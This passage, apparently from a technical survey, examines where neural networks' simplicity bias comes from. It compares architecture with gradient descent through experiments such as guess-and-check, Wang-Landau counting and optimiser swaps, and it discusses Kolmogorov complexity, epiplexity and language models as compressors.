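The loss has no term for the margin, but its shape moves the weights toward the maximum-margin direction. Once the classifier is confident, an example with score m = y(w·x) contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). An example with a score of 5 therefore contributes about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10, so the examples nearest the boundary eventually determine its position. The distance from the maximum-margin direction typically falls only as 1/log t after t steps, so halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps in total.

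This bias concerns the end point of training, and more training strengthens it. It also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and his co-authors stress that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, changes the bias. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) recounts that Lyu and Li extended the theorem to a class of deep networks in 2020, and saw margins continue to grow on image tasks after the training error had reached zero.

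### From simple to complex in images and text

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) provided early evidence from ordinary training in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as the networks memorised the random ones. Their decision boundaries became more complex over the same period. The networks had evidently learned the common patterns before the noise.

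For text, the closest counterpart is distributional simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple statistics of the data before more complicated ones. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* by making simplified copies, or clones, of a collection of children's stories. In a clone, words influence each other only in groups up to a certain size. With a limit of three, for example, two words can jointly affect a third, as "not" and "bad" do in the phrase "not bad".

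To make the clones, Rende and colleagues trained special transformers in which the number of layers fixes the largest group the model can represent:

largest group = 2^(n−1) + 1 for n layers

The researchers used models with two, four and six layers, which allow groups of 3, 9 and 33 tokens respectively. They made clones of 620 real stories by repeatedly resampling the words with each model. The simplest clone contains text such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories, and measured its loss on each clone during training.

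For about the first 6,000 steps, the losses on all the clones were almost the same, which suggests the model was using only the simple statistics they share. The loss on the three-token clone changed little after 10,000 steps, the loss on the nine-token clone levelled off after 30,000, and the loss on the 33-token clone was still falling at 100,000. A small GPT-style model trained to predict the next token showed the same order, as did a model trained on Wikipedia text. However, the models were small, and the sampling may have left unwanted correlations in the clones.

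Larger language models also progress from short patterns to longer ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including two designs that are not transformers. It compared the models' predictions with n-gram probabilities, which are based on counts of how often a word follows the n − 1 words before it. The predictions were closest to single-word frequencies early in training, then to two-word probabilities, and so on up to five words. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined.

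In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied skills instead of word statistics. They tracked 91 small tasks in models with up to 13 billion weights and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but much less so when the researchers measured each model against its own best score. Some tasks combined two others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts, but in 19 it came before one of them and in 3 before both.

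None of these language results separates simplicity from frequency. A two-word sequence occurs at least as often as any three-word sequence that contains it, so a model that learned common patterns first would also progress from short to long. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that simplicity bias in general is really a bias towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, which may happen to be simple because of nature or how people collect data.

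### Changing only the optimiser

The most direct evidence that training contributes to the bias comes from experiments that hold the architecture and data fixed. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser. The gradient for a layer is a table of numbers that can be split into separate directions of different strengths. Gradient descent moves furthest along the strongest directions. Muon makes all the strengths equal before it updates the weights, which removes the advantage of the dominant patterns.

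In one experiment, a small transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers from sequences with a fixed jump of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, it did nearly as well on the unseen jump of −2 as on the familiar jump of 2. When trained with Muon, it learned the training jumps but did poorly on −2. The weights suggest this is because the SGD model relied mainly on one attention head in a layer, while the Muon model used its heads more evenly and seemed to learn each jump separately.

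A weaker simplicity bias can help. The same researchers trained image networks on digits with an added pixel whose position gave away the answer. SGD relied more on the digit than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) found that SAM, an optimiser that looks for regions where the loss stays low, learns different patterns more evenly than gradient descent. The paper gives this as a major reason transformers trained with SAM generalise better.

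The optimiser can therefore change what a network learns. It is harder to judge how much this matters for large language models, because much of the theory describes SGD, which they do not use. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with SGD. Adam has long been the usual choice, and DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon.

### Learned first, or kept at the end

The order in which a network learns patterns may not affect how it finally fits its training data. In the linear calculation, every error with a positive eigenvalue eventually disappears, and a small eigenvalue only delays this. The networks that Arpit and colleagues trained also fitted the random labels in the end. A preference that consists only of an order therefore lasts if training stops before the network learns the slow patterns, or if the network runs out of capacity for them. Large language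 models usually see most of their text only a few times, so training may often stop before they learn rare details. Separate biases in the final solution, such as the one towards large margins, can still affect answers on new inputs.

An early advantage can also become permanent when a simple feature and a complex one explain the same examples. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset with 50 features, each of which could predict the label perfectly on its own. One feature separated the two classes with a single cut-off. In the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cut-offs. They then scrambled features in the test data to see which ones the trained networks used. Scrambling all 49 complex features did not affect performance, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

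They found the same with images that combined a digit and a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, and the networks ignored the photographs completely. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so they were not too hard to learn.

In a further test, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, still predicted all of them. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy on new data, while those trained with it relied on it exclusively and reached about 95%. The latter still got more than 98% of their training examples right, so they must have memorised many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong instead of learning a rule that covered every example.

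The loss is a likely explanation. Once the simple feature gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient for that example is only about a hundredth of its maximum, so little gradient remains for learning the complex feature. The linear calculation does not capture this because each pattern there has its own error, which does not shrink when the network learns another pattern. The maximum-margin theorem does not account for the effect either, since a classifier that used all 50 features would have had a much larger margin. However, the experiments do not show that gradient descent in particular is responsible, because the effect appeared with several optimisers and architectures.

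Marty and colleagues tested their two-part-code theory on a partly synthetic benchmark and found that as the training set grew, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) argues that in language models, too, the training text determines whether a model prefers a rule based on word order or one based on sentence structure.

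In Krestnikov's corpus of correct and wrong answers, a rule for the correct answers cannot displace the random errors in this way, because it does not explain them. As a model becomes more confident in the correct answer to a problem, its loss on the document with the random error rises, and so does the pressure to memorise that document.

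## Whether randomly drawn networks generalise like trained ones

If simplicity bias comes mostly from the architecture, weights drawn at random until they fit the training examples should generalise about as well as weights found by gradient descent. If it comes mostly from gradient descent, the random weights should do clearly worse. This comparison is also the most direct test of the volume hypothesis, the idea that most weight settings that fit the data generalise well.

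### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, using a procedure they call guess and check. They draw every weight at random, test the network on the training examples and discard it unless it gets all of them right. The remaining networks are a fair sample of all the weight settings that fit the training examples, so their average test accuracy shows how well a typical one generalises.

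The method is extremely slow because a function that answers yes or no at random fits 16 examples with a probability of one in 65,536, and 32 examples with a probability of about one in 4.3 billion. The researchers therefore used only 2 to 32 training images, from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. Some settings of those weights fit every training image and misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the training images did not guarantee good generalisation.

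The random networks did much better than linear classifiers, and their test accuracy was close to that of networks trained with SGD. However, the researchers compared only networks with a similar training loss, after rescaling the weights to a standard size. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do "much much better" without this matching, because most of the random networks had a higher loss. For larger training sets, they used gradient-free searches, such as one that changes a single weight at a time, and again found accuracy similar to SGD's. They note that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis, because a step-by-step search is not random sampling.

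There is a theoretical reason to expect guessing to work at all. If each guess fits the data with probability p, the search takes about 1/p guesses, so in effect it chooses from about 1/p functions. The fewer functions it tries, the less likely it is that one of them fits by luck, and the number of examples needed grows only with log(1/p). Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, showed that p can be surprisingly large in a wide network. Suppose that a narrow two-layer network produced the labels and that every weight takes one of Q values, including zero. A wider network computes the same function if some of its hidden units copy those of the narrow one and the rest have output weights of zero. Hence

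p ≥ Q^−(d₀·d₁* + d₁)

where d₀ is the number of inputs, d₁* the number of hidden units in the narrow network and d₁ the number in the wide one. With 100 inputs, 2 and 1,000 hidden units and four possible values per weight, this gives a code length of at most 2,400 bits. Listing all 101,000 weights of the wide network would take 202,000 bits. The input weights of the unused units can have any value, so they add nothing to the length.

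The guarantee is weaker when some training labels are wrong. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* that random networks that fit noisy labels show "tempered" overfitting, in which the error on new data stays above the best achievable level but below that of guessing. These theorems explain how random networks can generalise, but they don't show whether trained networks do better.

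### A better starting point for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024) argued in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the original comparison put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and his co-authors drew the starting weights uniformly from −1 to 1, which makes the network's outputs very large. As soon as such a network classifies its training examples correctly, its loss and gradient are close to zero, so training practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of the examples.

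Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks that fit them by each method. The random networks found by guess and check averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images, and SGD from the original starting weights averaged 83.6%. With a standard initialisation, which scales the starting weights to suit the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. The change did not affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights of a layer in a ReLU network by a positive number scales the outputs but leaves the classification unchanged.

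In another experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from random networks that already fit all the training images. Accuracy on new images improved in almost every case, so gradient descent was doing more than finding weights that fit. The maximum-margin bias is a plausible explanation, because the trained networks also had larger margins. Peleg and Hein concluded that networks that generalise as well as those SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume of fitting networks.

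This result contradicts the volume hypothesis for very small training sets. The architecture still seems to help, since the random networks were right on more than four fifths of the new images, while an unbiased learner would be right on half. A great many functions fit 32 examples, but Peleg and Hein could not test larger training sets because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples.

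### The high-entropy advantage

Physicists have long had ways to estimate volumes too small to find by random sampling. Here, the entropy of a state is the logarithm of the volume of weight space that produces a given training loss and test accuracy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) estimates this entropy for a tiny network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among states with no training errors, those with the highest entropy had very high test accuracy, and adding layers raised that accuracy.

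Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, applied molecular simulation methods to four tasks and found that networks typical of those that fit the training data could outperform trained ones, which they call the high-entropy advantage. On MNIST, the highest-entropy networks reached an accuracy of about 76%, compared with about 68% for SGD. A related study, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, found a larger advantage in networks that show grokking, meaning that they start to perform well on new data long after fitting their training data. Its explanation is that gradient-based optimisers can settle too quickly and get trapped in weights that generalise badly, much as a liquid turns to glass when it cools too fast.

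The MNIST experiment used far more data than guess and check can handle, but it was still small, with 250 images and a network of 362 weights. The advantage shrank as networks became wider and was gone at a width of 1,000. One of the four tasks is labelled language modelling, but it involved training only a small regression network on top of a frozen chemistry model, so it provides no evidence about how a language model learns from text.

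### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau method

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the two sets of experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They looked at the range in between, with 30, 300 or 600 training images from ten classes. Every weight in their networks was either 1 or −1, which turns volume into a count. A network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, and the quantity to estimate is

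g(A, Q) = number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q

Direct counting is impossible when N is about 76,000. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which dates from 2001, estimates the counts with a random walk through the settings. It begins with the same estimate for every pair of accuracies. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights, computes the new accuracies A′ and Q′, and accepts the change with probability

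min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

using the current estimates. It then multiplies the estimate for the pair where the walk now stands by a factor f, which is initially about 2.718. Common pairs soon acquire high estimates, so the walk enters them less readily and spends more time in rare ones. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The algorithm replaces f with its square root and repeats the process to refine them.

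A network drawn at random from the settings that get every training image right will almost certainly have the test accuracy with the highest count, because the counts fall steeply on either side. Pakman and his co-authors ran several walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the slowest case took 645 hours. They estimated the counts for three convolutional networks: a base model with 75,958 weights, a slightly deeper one with 76,282 and a wider one with 151,862. The datasets were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of random networks and then of networks trained in small batches (SGD), with the gap in brackets.

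| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 (27.4) | 66.6 / 78.3 (11.7) | 75.0 / 81.7 (6.7) |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 (16.7) | 70.5 / 77.0 (6.5) | 72.9 / 80.0 (7.1) |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 (27.1) | 68.7 / 83.6 (14.9) | 77.1 / 87.3 (10.2) |
| Fashion, base | 31.7 / 56.3 (24.6) | 62.1 / 69.4 (7.3) | 67.3 / 75.7 (8.4) |
| Fashion, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 (17.5) | 61.5 / 67.6 (6.1) | 65.6 / 72.4 (6.8) |
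| Fashion, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 (25.6) | 62.0 / 76.9 (14.9) | 68.1 / 79.8 (11.7) |

In every row the gap is much smaller at 600 images than at 30. Most of the fall comes before 300 images, and between 300 and 600 the gap grows slightly in three rows: the deeper network on MNIST, and the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. These increases may be noise, since they are about one percentage point or less and SGD's results varied by several points between runs. When the researchers trained on all the images at once instead of in small batches, the gap grew only for the deeper network on MNIST, from 8.3 to 12.6 points.

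With more training images, the advantage of training shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio of error rates. At 30 MNIST images, the random base networks made about 1.7 times as many errors as those trained on all the images at once. At 600 images, they made about 2.2 times as many (25.0% against 11.5%). The gap in percentage points shrank partly because both error rates fell.

Pakman and his co-authors suggest that the amount of data probably explains the earlier disagreement. It can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and his co-authors found that random networks generalised better than SGD-trained ones with 250 images, whereas in Pakman's experiments they still generalised worse with 600. But the networks also differed enormously in size. Yang's network of 362 weights had about 0.7 training images per weight, while Pakman's base model had at most 0.008. More data may therefore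 narrow the gap only when there is enough of it relative to the size of the network, but nobody has tested this with a single method across both ranges of images per weight.

The counts also became more sharply peaked as the training set grew, with nearly all fitting networks having almost the same test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues attribute this to the architecture's simplicity bias, because each new example removes functions that fitted the earlier ones and leaves the prior's weight on a smaller set. In their view, the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias and cannot replace it as an explanation. Whether a function generalises well depends on the data it is later tested on, while the prior P(f) depends only on the network.

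### Width and depth

Gradient descent's advantage over randomly drawn networks seems to grow with width. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, extra width improved SGD but barely changed the results of guess and check or the probability that a random network fits the data. Pakman and his co-authors found that width helped the random networks slightly in most cases but helped SGD more. With 300 and 600 images, the gap was larger for the wider network than for the base model on both datasets. The high-entropy advantage also disappears in wide networks, which is consistent with this pattern.

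In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which the network is a product of matrices, with or without a nonlinear activation between them. A typical task is to fill in the missing entries of a table, which is possible only if the table has some structure, such as every row being a multiple of the same row. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices become wider, and that gradient descent generalises better than guess and check in this setting. Greater depth improves guess and check.

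Some facts about random matrices make both results plausible. Each entry in the product of two wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, and the entries become nearly independent of each other as the width grows. The known entries then provide almost no information about the missing ones. In a product of many matrices of fixed width, by contrast, one direction dominates, so the rows are nearly multiples of one another. Depth therefore creates a bias towards simple tables before training.

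The experiments on depth are less consistent. Peleg and Hein found that extra layers made guess and check worse and either harmed SGD or made no difference, and Pakman's group saw mixed effects. Depth helped in both the spiral study and the theorem, but the theorem concerns a matrix product, which is very different from a network that classifies images. Extra layers seem to strengthen or weaken the built-in bias depending on the architecture and the target.

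Randomly drawn networks generalise far better than an unbiased learner would, so the architecture must contribute to generalisation. Gradient descent also contributes, because trained networks usually generalise better than random ones, especially when the networks are wide and there is little data. The relative size of the two contributions varies between networks.

### What this means for language models

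No one has carried out such a test on a language model at scale. Guess and check is hopeless for such models, given the odds that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for a small Pythia model, and the Wang-Landau runs took weeks even for networks with 152,000 weights or fewer. Researchers can estimate the volume around one trained model, but that answers a narrower question. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that the volume hypothesis could be true even if each good region is small, provided there are enough of them.

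Scherlis and Belrose favour a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the chance that training ends in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the whole neighbourhood that contains it. Within that neighbourhood, the optimiser may favour some points over others. They suggest that Adam often generalises worse than SGD because it may partly undo the uneven relation between weights and functions, which would reduce the advantage that simple functions have. They propose testing the hypothesis by estimating how many starting points lead to a given behaviour after training.

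Random guessing works on language models after pretraining. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The share of changes that improved performance on a given task rose with model size. In most of their experiments on several model families, selecting the best 50 random variants and combining their answers by vote matched or beat standard methods of further training. However, some of the gain came from better formatting of the answers, and some of the competing methods got only one attempt per question. The improved variants also tended to do worse on other tasks. These results show that useful weights are common near those of a large pretrained model. They are weak evidence about pretraining itself, because small random changes to an untrained network in a simpler experiment had practically no effect.

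A preference for consistent content in language models could come from either the optimiser or the architecture, so this dispute has limited bearing on whether they have one. The source would matter to someone who wanted to change the preference, since a bias from the optimiser might weaken with a switch from Adam to Muon, while one from the architecture should largely survive it. The experiments also all concern networks that fit all or very nearly all of their training examples, whereas pretraining usually stops well short of that point.

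## The objection that simplicity depends on the learner

Every result so far relies on a chosen measure of simplicity, such as Lempel-Ziv compression or the number of hidden units. Critics object that no such choice is neutral. They argue that every learner is biased towards simplicity by some measure, so saying that neural networks have this bias means little without specifying the measure.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

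Kolmogorov complexity seems to avoid the problem because it allows every possible program. But a program has to be in some language, and an object with a short program in one language may need a long one in another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. Let U and V be two universal computers, or equivalently two general-purpose programming languages. Putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of any program for V turns it into a program for U. The interpreter's length is the same for every program, so an object's complexity on U exceeds its complexity on V by at most that length. The argument also works in the other direction, and therefore

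|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. A single constant thus covers the difference between Lisp and Python for all strings, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out. However, the theorem sets no general limit on the size of c, which *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) describes as arbitrarily large in practice.

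A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can change which of two short strings counts as simpler. Suppose in language A the string "01" repeated 16 times has a 12-bit program, while a particular record of 32 coin tosses needs 35 bits. Language B is the same as A except that the program "0" prints that record, and every program from A must start with an extra "1".

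| String | Shortest program in A | Shortest program in B |
|---|---|---|
| "01" repeated 16 times | 12 bits | 13 bits |
| The 32 coin tosses | 35 bits | 1 bit |

The length of a string's shortest description never differs by more than 34 bits between the two languages, as the theorem requires, but which of these two strings is simpler depends on the language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a tailor-made language of this kind. According to *LT^2C^2* (2013), the dependence on the machine is a "fundamental problem" for short sequences, since for any given sequence there is a machine that makes it minimally complex.

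Language B is contrived, but less contrived languages can also differ on which rule is simpler. Krestnikov's wrong rule for brackets, a(b + c) = ab + c, is one symbol shorter than the correct rule, a(b + c) = ab + ac, so it may be simpler in a language for rewriting text. In a language with algebra built in, a single instruction expands the bracket correctly, and producing the wrong answer takes extra instructions.

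Andrei Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the arbitrariness completely. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes him as supposing that reasonable choices would give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is small for a long book, but the functions in the Oxford group's main experiments are strings of only 128 bits, so a constant of a few hundred bits could reverse any ranking of them.

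### Every predictor has its own code

In *Solomonoff induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg extends the objection from programming languages to learners. Every predictor can be used as a code, and the data to which it assigns the highest probability are always the simplest in that code. For example, a learner could have one long record of coin tosses built into it and assign a high probability to seeing that record again. The learner's code for the record would be very short, so in that sense the learner is biased towards simple data.

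Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction seems to offer a universal standard. Roughly, his predictor gives every possible program of l bits a weight of 2^−l and predicts the next bit from the programs that agree with the data so far. Its predictions converge to the correct ones on every sequence a computer can generate. Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity to neural networks, which also leave all functions available but are strongly biased towards the simple ones.

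Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much. Solomonoff's guarantee requires only that every computable hypothesis receives some weight, so it does not show that the predictions are good because they favour short programs. Solomonoff's predictor is also uncomputable, and no computable predictor, and therefore no real learner, has the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence in which each bit is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. Any real predictor also counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of universal computer and time limit, so describing a network this way does not distinguish it from other predictors.

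### A measure fixed in advance

These arguments count against a universal simplicity bias, but a claim about simplicity can still be informative if the measure is chosen beforehand. Lempel-Ziv compression was not designed to suit neural networks, so it might not have matched the functions that random weights tend to produce, and with some activation functions the match is much weaker. The imaginary learner with the built-in coin tosses would fail the same test, because Lempel-Ziv compression cannot shorten that sequence of tosses.

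Sterkenburg accepts that a match of this kind is "interesting and possibly significant", but regards it as a starting point for finding out which kinds of data the bias is appropriate for. The strings are too short for the invariance theorem to settle this, so the match has to be tested separately for each kind of learner and data.

Lempel-Ziv compression is a poor guide to what a language model can learn, because it detects little except repetition. It finds no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can compute them. Kolmogorov complexity has the opposite fault, since it counts any pattern that a program could exploit, however long the program takes to run.

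### Short programs that look like noise

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. Suppose the program is 5,000 bits long, the seed 256 bits and the output a million bits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is then at most about 5,300 bits, which makes it very simple for its length. But a learner that sees only the output does not know the seed, and there are 2^256 seeds to try.

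Cryptographers call a generator secure if no feasible algorithm can tell its output from coin tosses more than negligibly better than by guessing. An algorithm is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed length. A feasible algorithm also cannot predict the next bit of a secure generator's output noticeably better than by guessing. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

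In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues propose a measure that treats this output as noise. They start from the two-part code and admit only programs that can calculate the probability of the data within T steps. The best of these programs is

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length and E denotes an average over the possible datasets X. The two parts of the minimum then get separate names:

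epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can usefully extract from the data. Time-bounded entropy is the amount that the learner still cannot predict. A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every bit a probability of one half. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 forever has very little of either.

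Finzi and colleagues prove that the n-bit output of a secure generator looks like coin tosses to learners with a feasible running time. Probabilities add up to one, so a program can give a probability of 2^−(n−t) or more to at most 2^(n−t) strings. Coin tosses produce one of these strings with a probability of at most 2^−t. If the generator produced them much more often, someone could use the program to tell its output from coin tosses, so the generator would not be secure. A fast program therefore cannot save more than a few bits on average, and the time-bounded entropy is close to n. The one-line program for coin tosses gives a total of about n bits, and the best program's total cannot be longer, which leaves almost nothing for epiplexity.

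### Where transformers find the pattern

Training can change which sequences a model treats as noise, as work on weaker pseudo-random number generators shows. The simplest kind multiplies the last number by a, adds c and keeps the remainder after division by m. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) found that transformers could learn such generators with m as large as 2^32 and predict sequences whose values of a and c were not in the training data.

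In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) studied a harder family of generators, which scramble each number before output. The family includes the default generator of NumPy, a widely used software library. With m = 2^16, models trained on one type of generator were almost perfect after seeing 128 numbers of a new sequence. With m = 2^20, a model trained from scratch was still only 4% accurate at the 640th number after 75,000 steps, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Models that started from weights learned on m = 2^18 avoided the long plateau in training and became much more accurate. The type of generator was the same in both cases, so the earlier training made the pattern learnable within the available steps. NumPy's version has a 128-bit state, which is far larger than any they tested.

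### Measuring structure in data

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity with transformers. One estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, much like the regret in a prequential code. For a more rigorous estimate, they trained a "student" network on text generated by a "teacher" network and added up how far the two networks' predictions differed at each step. For each amount of compute, they looked for the model size and length of training that gave the shortest total code. The first estimate was usually several times larger than the second, but the two correlated well. Both depend on a particular architecture and optimiser, which limits their use in a general theory of information but suits a question about language models. Both also take a lot of compute, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither provides a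 signal that can be computed easily for each training batch.

The clearest experiment used cellular automata. Each one is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule. The transformers received a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later.

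| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Soon reaches its final level | Low | Low |
| 30 | Hardly falls | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The starting row determines the answer under all three rules, and the programs that compute it differ by only eight bits. Kolmogorov complexity therefore barely distinguishes the rules, although one was easy for the transformers, one was partly learnable and one was indistinguishable from noise.

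More computation can also make data simpler. In a version with 64 steps of rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With small compute budgets, the direct models had the shorter total code, and their epiplexity rose as they apparently learned a growing number of approximate regularities, such as how moving shapes collide. Above a certain budget, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. They had probably learned to simulate the rule itself, which has a short description but takes more computation to apply.

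The order of the data also matters. The researchers trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final board first. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict but raised epiplexity, because the model had to work out how the position came about. After further training, these models were better at judging who was ahead in a position, but no better at chess puzzles.

Most of the information in ordinary data was noise for these models. In samples of 5 billion tokens, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, but epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in each case. For the images, more than 99% of the information was random.

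### Consistent for whom?

Whether content is consistent depends on the learner as well as on the text. Suppose a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator with a secret seed chose every wrong answer in Krestnikov's corpus. One short program would produce all the errors, but a language model could not distinguish them from random ones. Cryptography is an extreme case, but models also fail to learn some ordinary deterministic error rules.

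The same condition applies to true statements. If a text gives two large prime numbers and then their product, a short calculation predicts the product. If it gives the product first, predicting the primes means factorising a large number, and there is no known fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Both texts are true, but the second is much harder for a learner with limited computing power to predict. A preference for consistent content would therefore favour the truth only where the model can find the pattern that true statements follow.

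For a given model, a set of answers counts as consistent if the model can find a pattern during training that makes the answers easier to predict from the questions. In the terms of Finzi and colleagues, the answers then have a much lower time-bounded entropy given the questions than random answers do. High epiplexity alone does not show that a model will favour the content, since rule 54 had the most structure but was slow to learn.

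If "consistent" just means "whatever the model learns", the claim that models favour consistent content is true by definition. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the measure of consistency before the test, as with Lempel-Ziv complexity. An experimenter could train one model on the wrong answers alone and check whether it can predict the wrong answers to new problems. They could then train a second model on both correct and wrong answers to see whether the correct ones lose their advantage when the errors are learnable.

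## The view that training is compression and so favours consistent content

According to the compression view, training should favour consistent content because answers that follow a pattern take fewer bits to store than answers that don't. There is strong evidence that language models compress well, and a theorem from October 2026 establishes when prediction and compression are the same task. It is much less clear that a shorter code leads models to favour consistent content.

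### Language models as general-purpose compressors

Chinchilla may have compressed Wikipedia well only because its training text included Wikipedia. Delétang and colleagues also tested it on a gigabyte of greyscale photographs and a gigabyte of recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. They report in their abstract that it compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%, but give 48.0% and 21.0% in their results table. On either set of figures, Chinchilla compressed the images more than PNG, an image format (58.5%), and the speech more than FLAC, an audio format (30.3%).

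Chinchilla had trained on web pages, books and code, so it must have picked up most of the regularities in each piece from the earlier part of that piece. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia could not do this, and they encoded the images at about twice their original size.

As with Wikipedia, including Chinchilla's weights makes the totals about 140 times the size of the original data. Smaller models can compress data even when their weights are included. A transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file, compressed the whole gigabyte to 17.7% of its original size, including the model's weights, compared with 23.0% for LZMA2, a strong general-purpose compressor. For any amount of data, there is a model size beyond which extra weights add more bits than they save.

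Models that compress text better also tend to perform better on other tasks. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, code and research papers, which it was unlikely to have seen in training. In all three areas, models that needed fewer bits tended to have higher average scores, with a correlation of about −0.95. The bit counts left out the bits needed to store the models' weights, which become negligible when a model compresses enough text. This result is not evidence about which of two conflicting answers a model will favour.

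### When prediction and compression are the same task

Arithmetic coding turns any good predictor into a good compressor. Using a compressor as a predictor has worked less well. Delétang and colleagues derived predictions from gzip by adding each possible next symbol to a sequence and comparing the compressed lengths. When they used these predictions to complete photographs, the results were much noisier than those from the language model Chinchilla.

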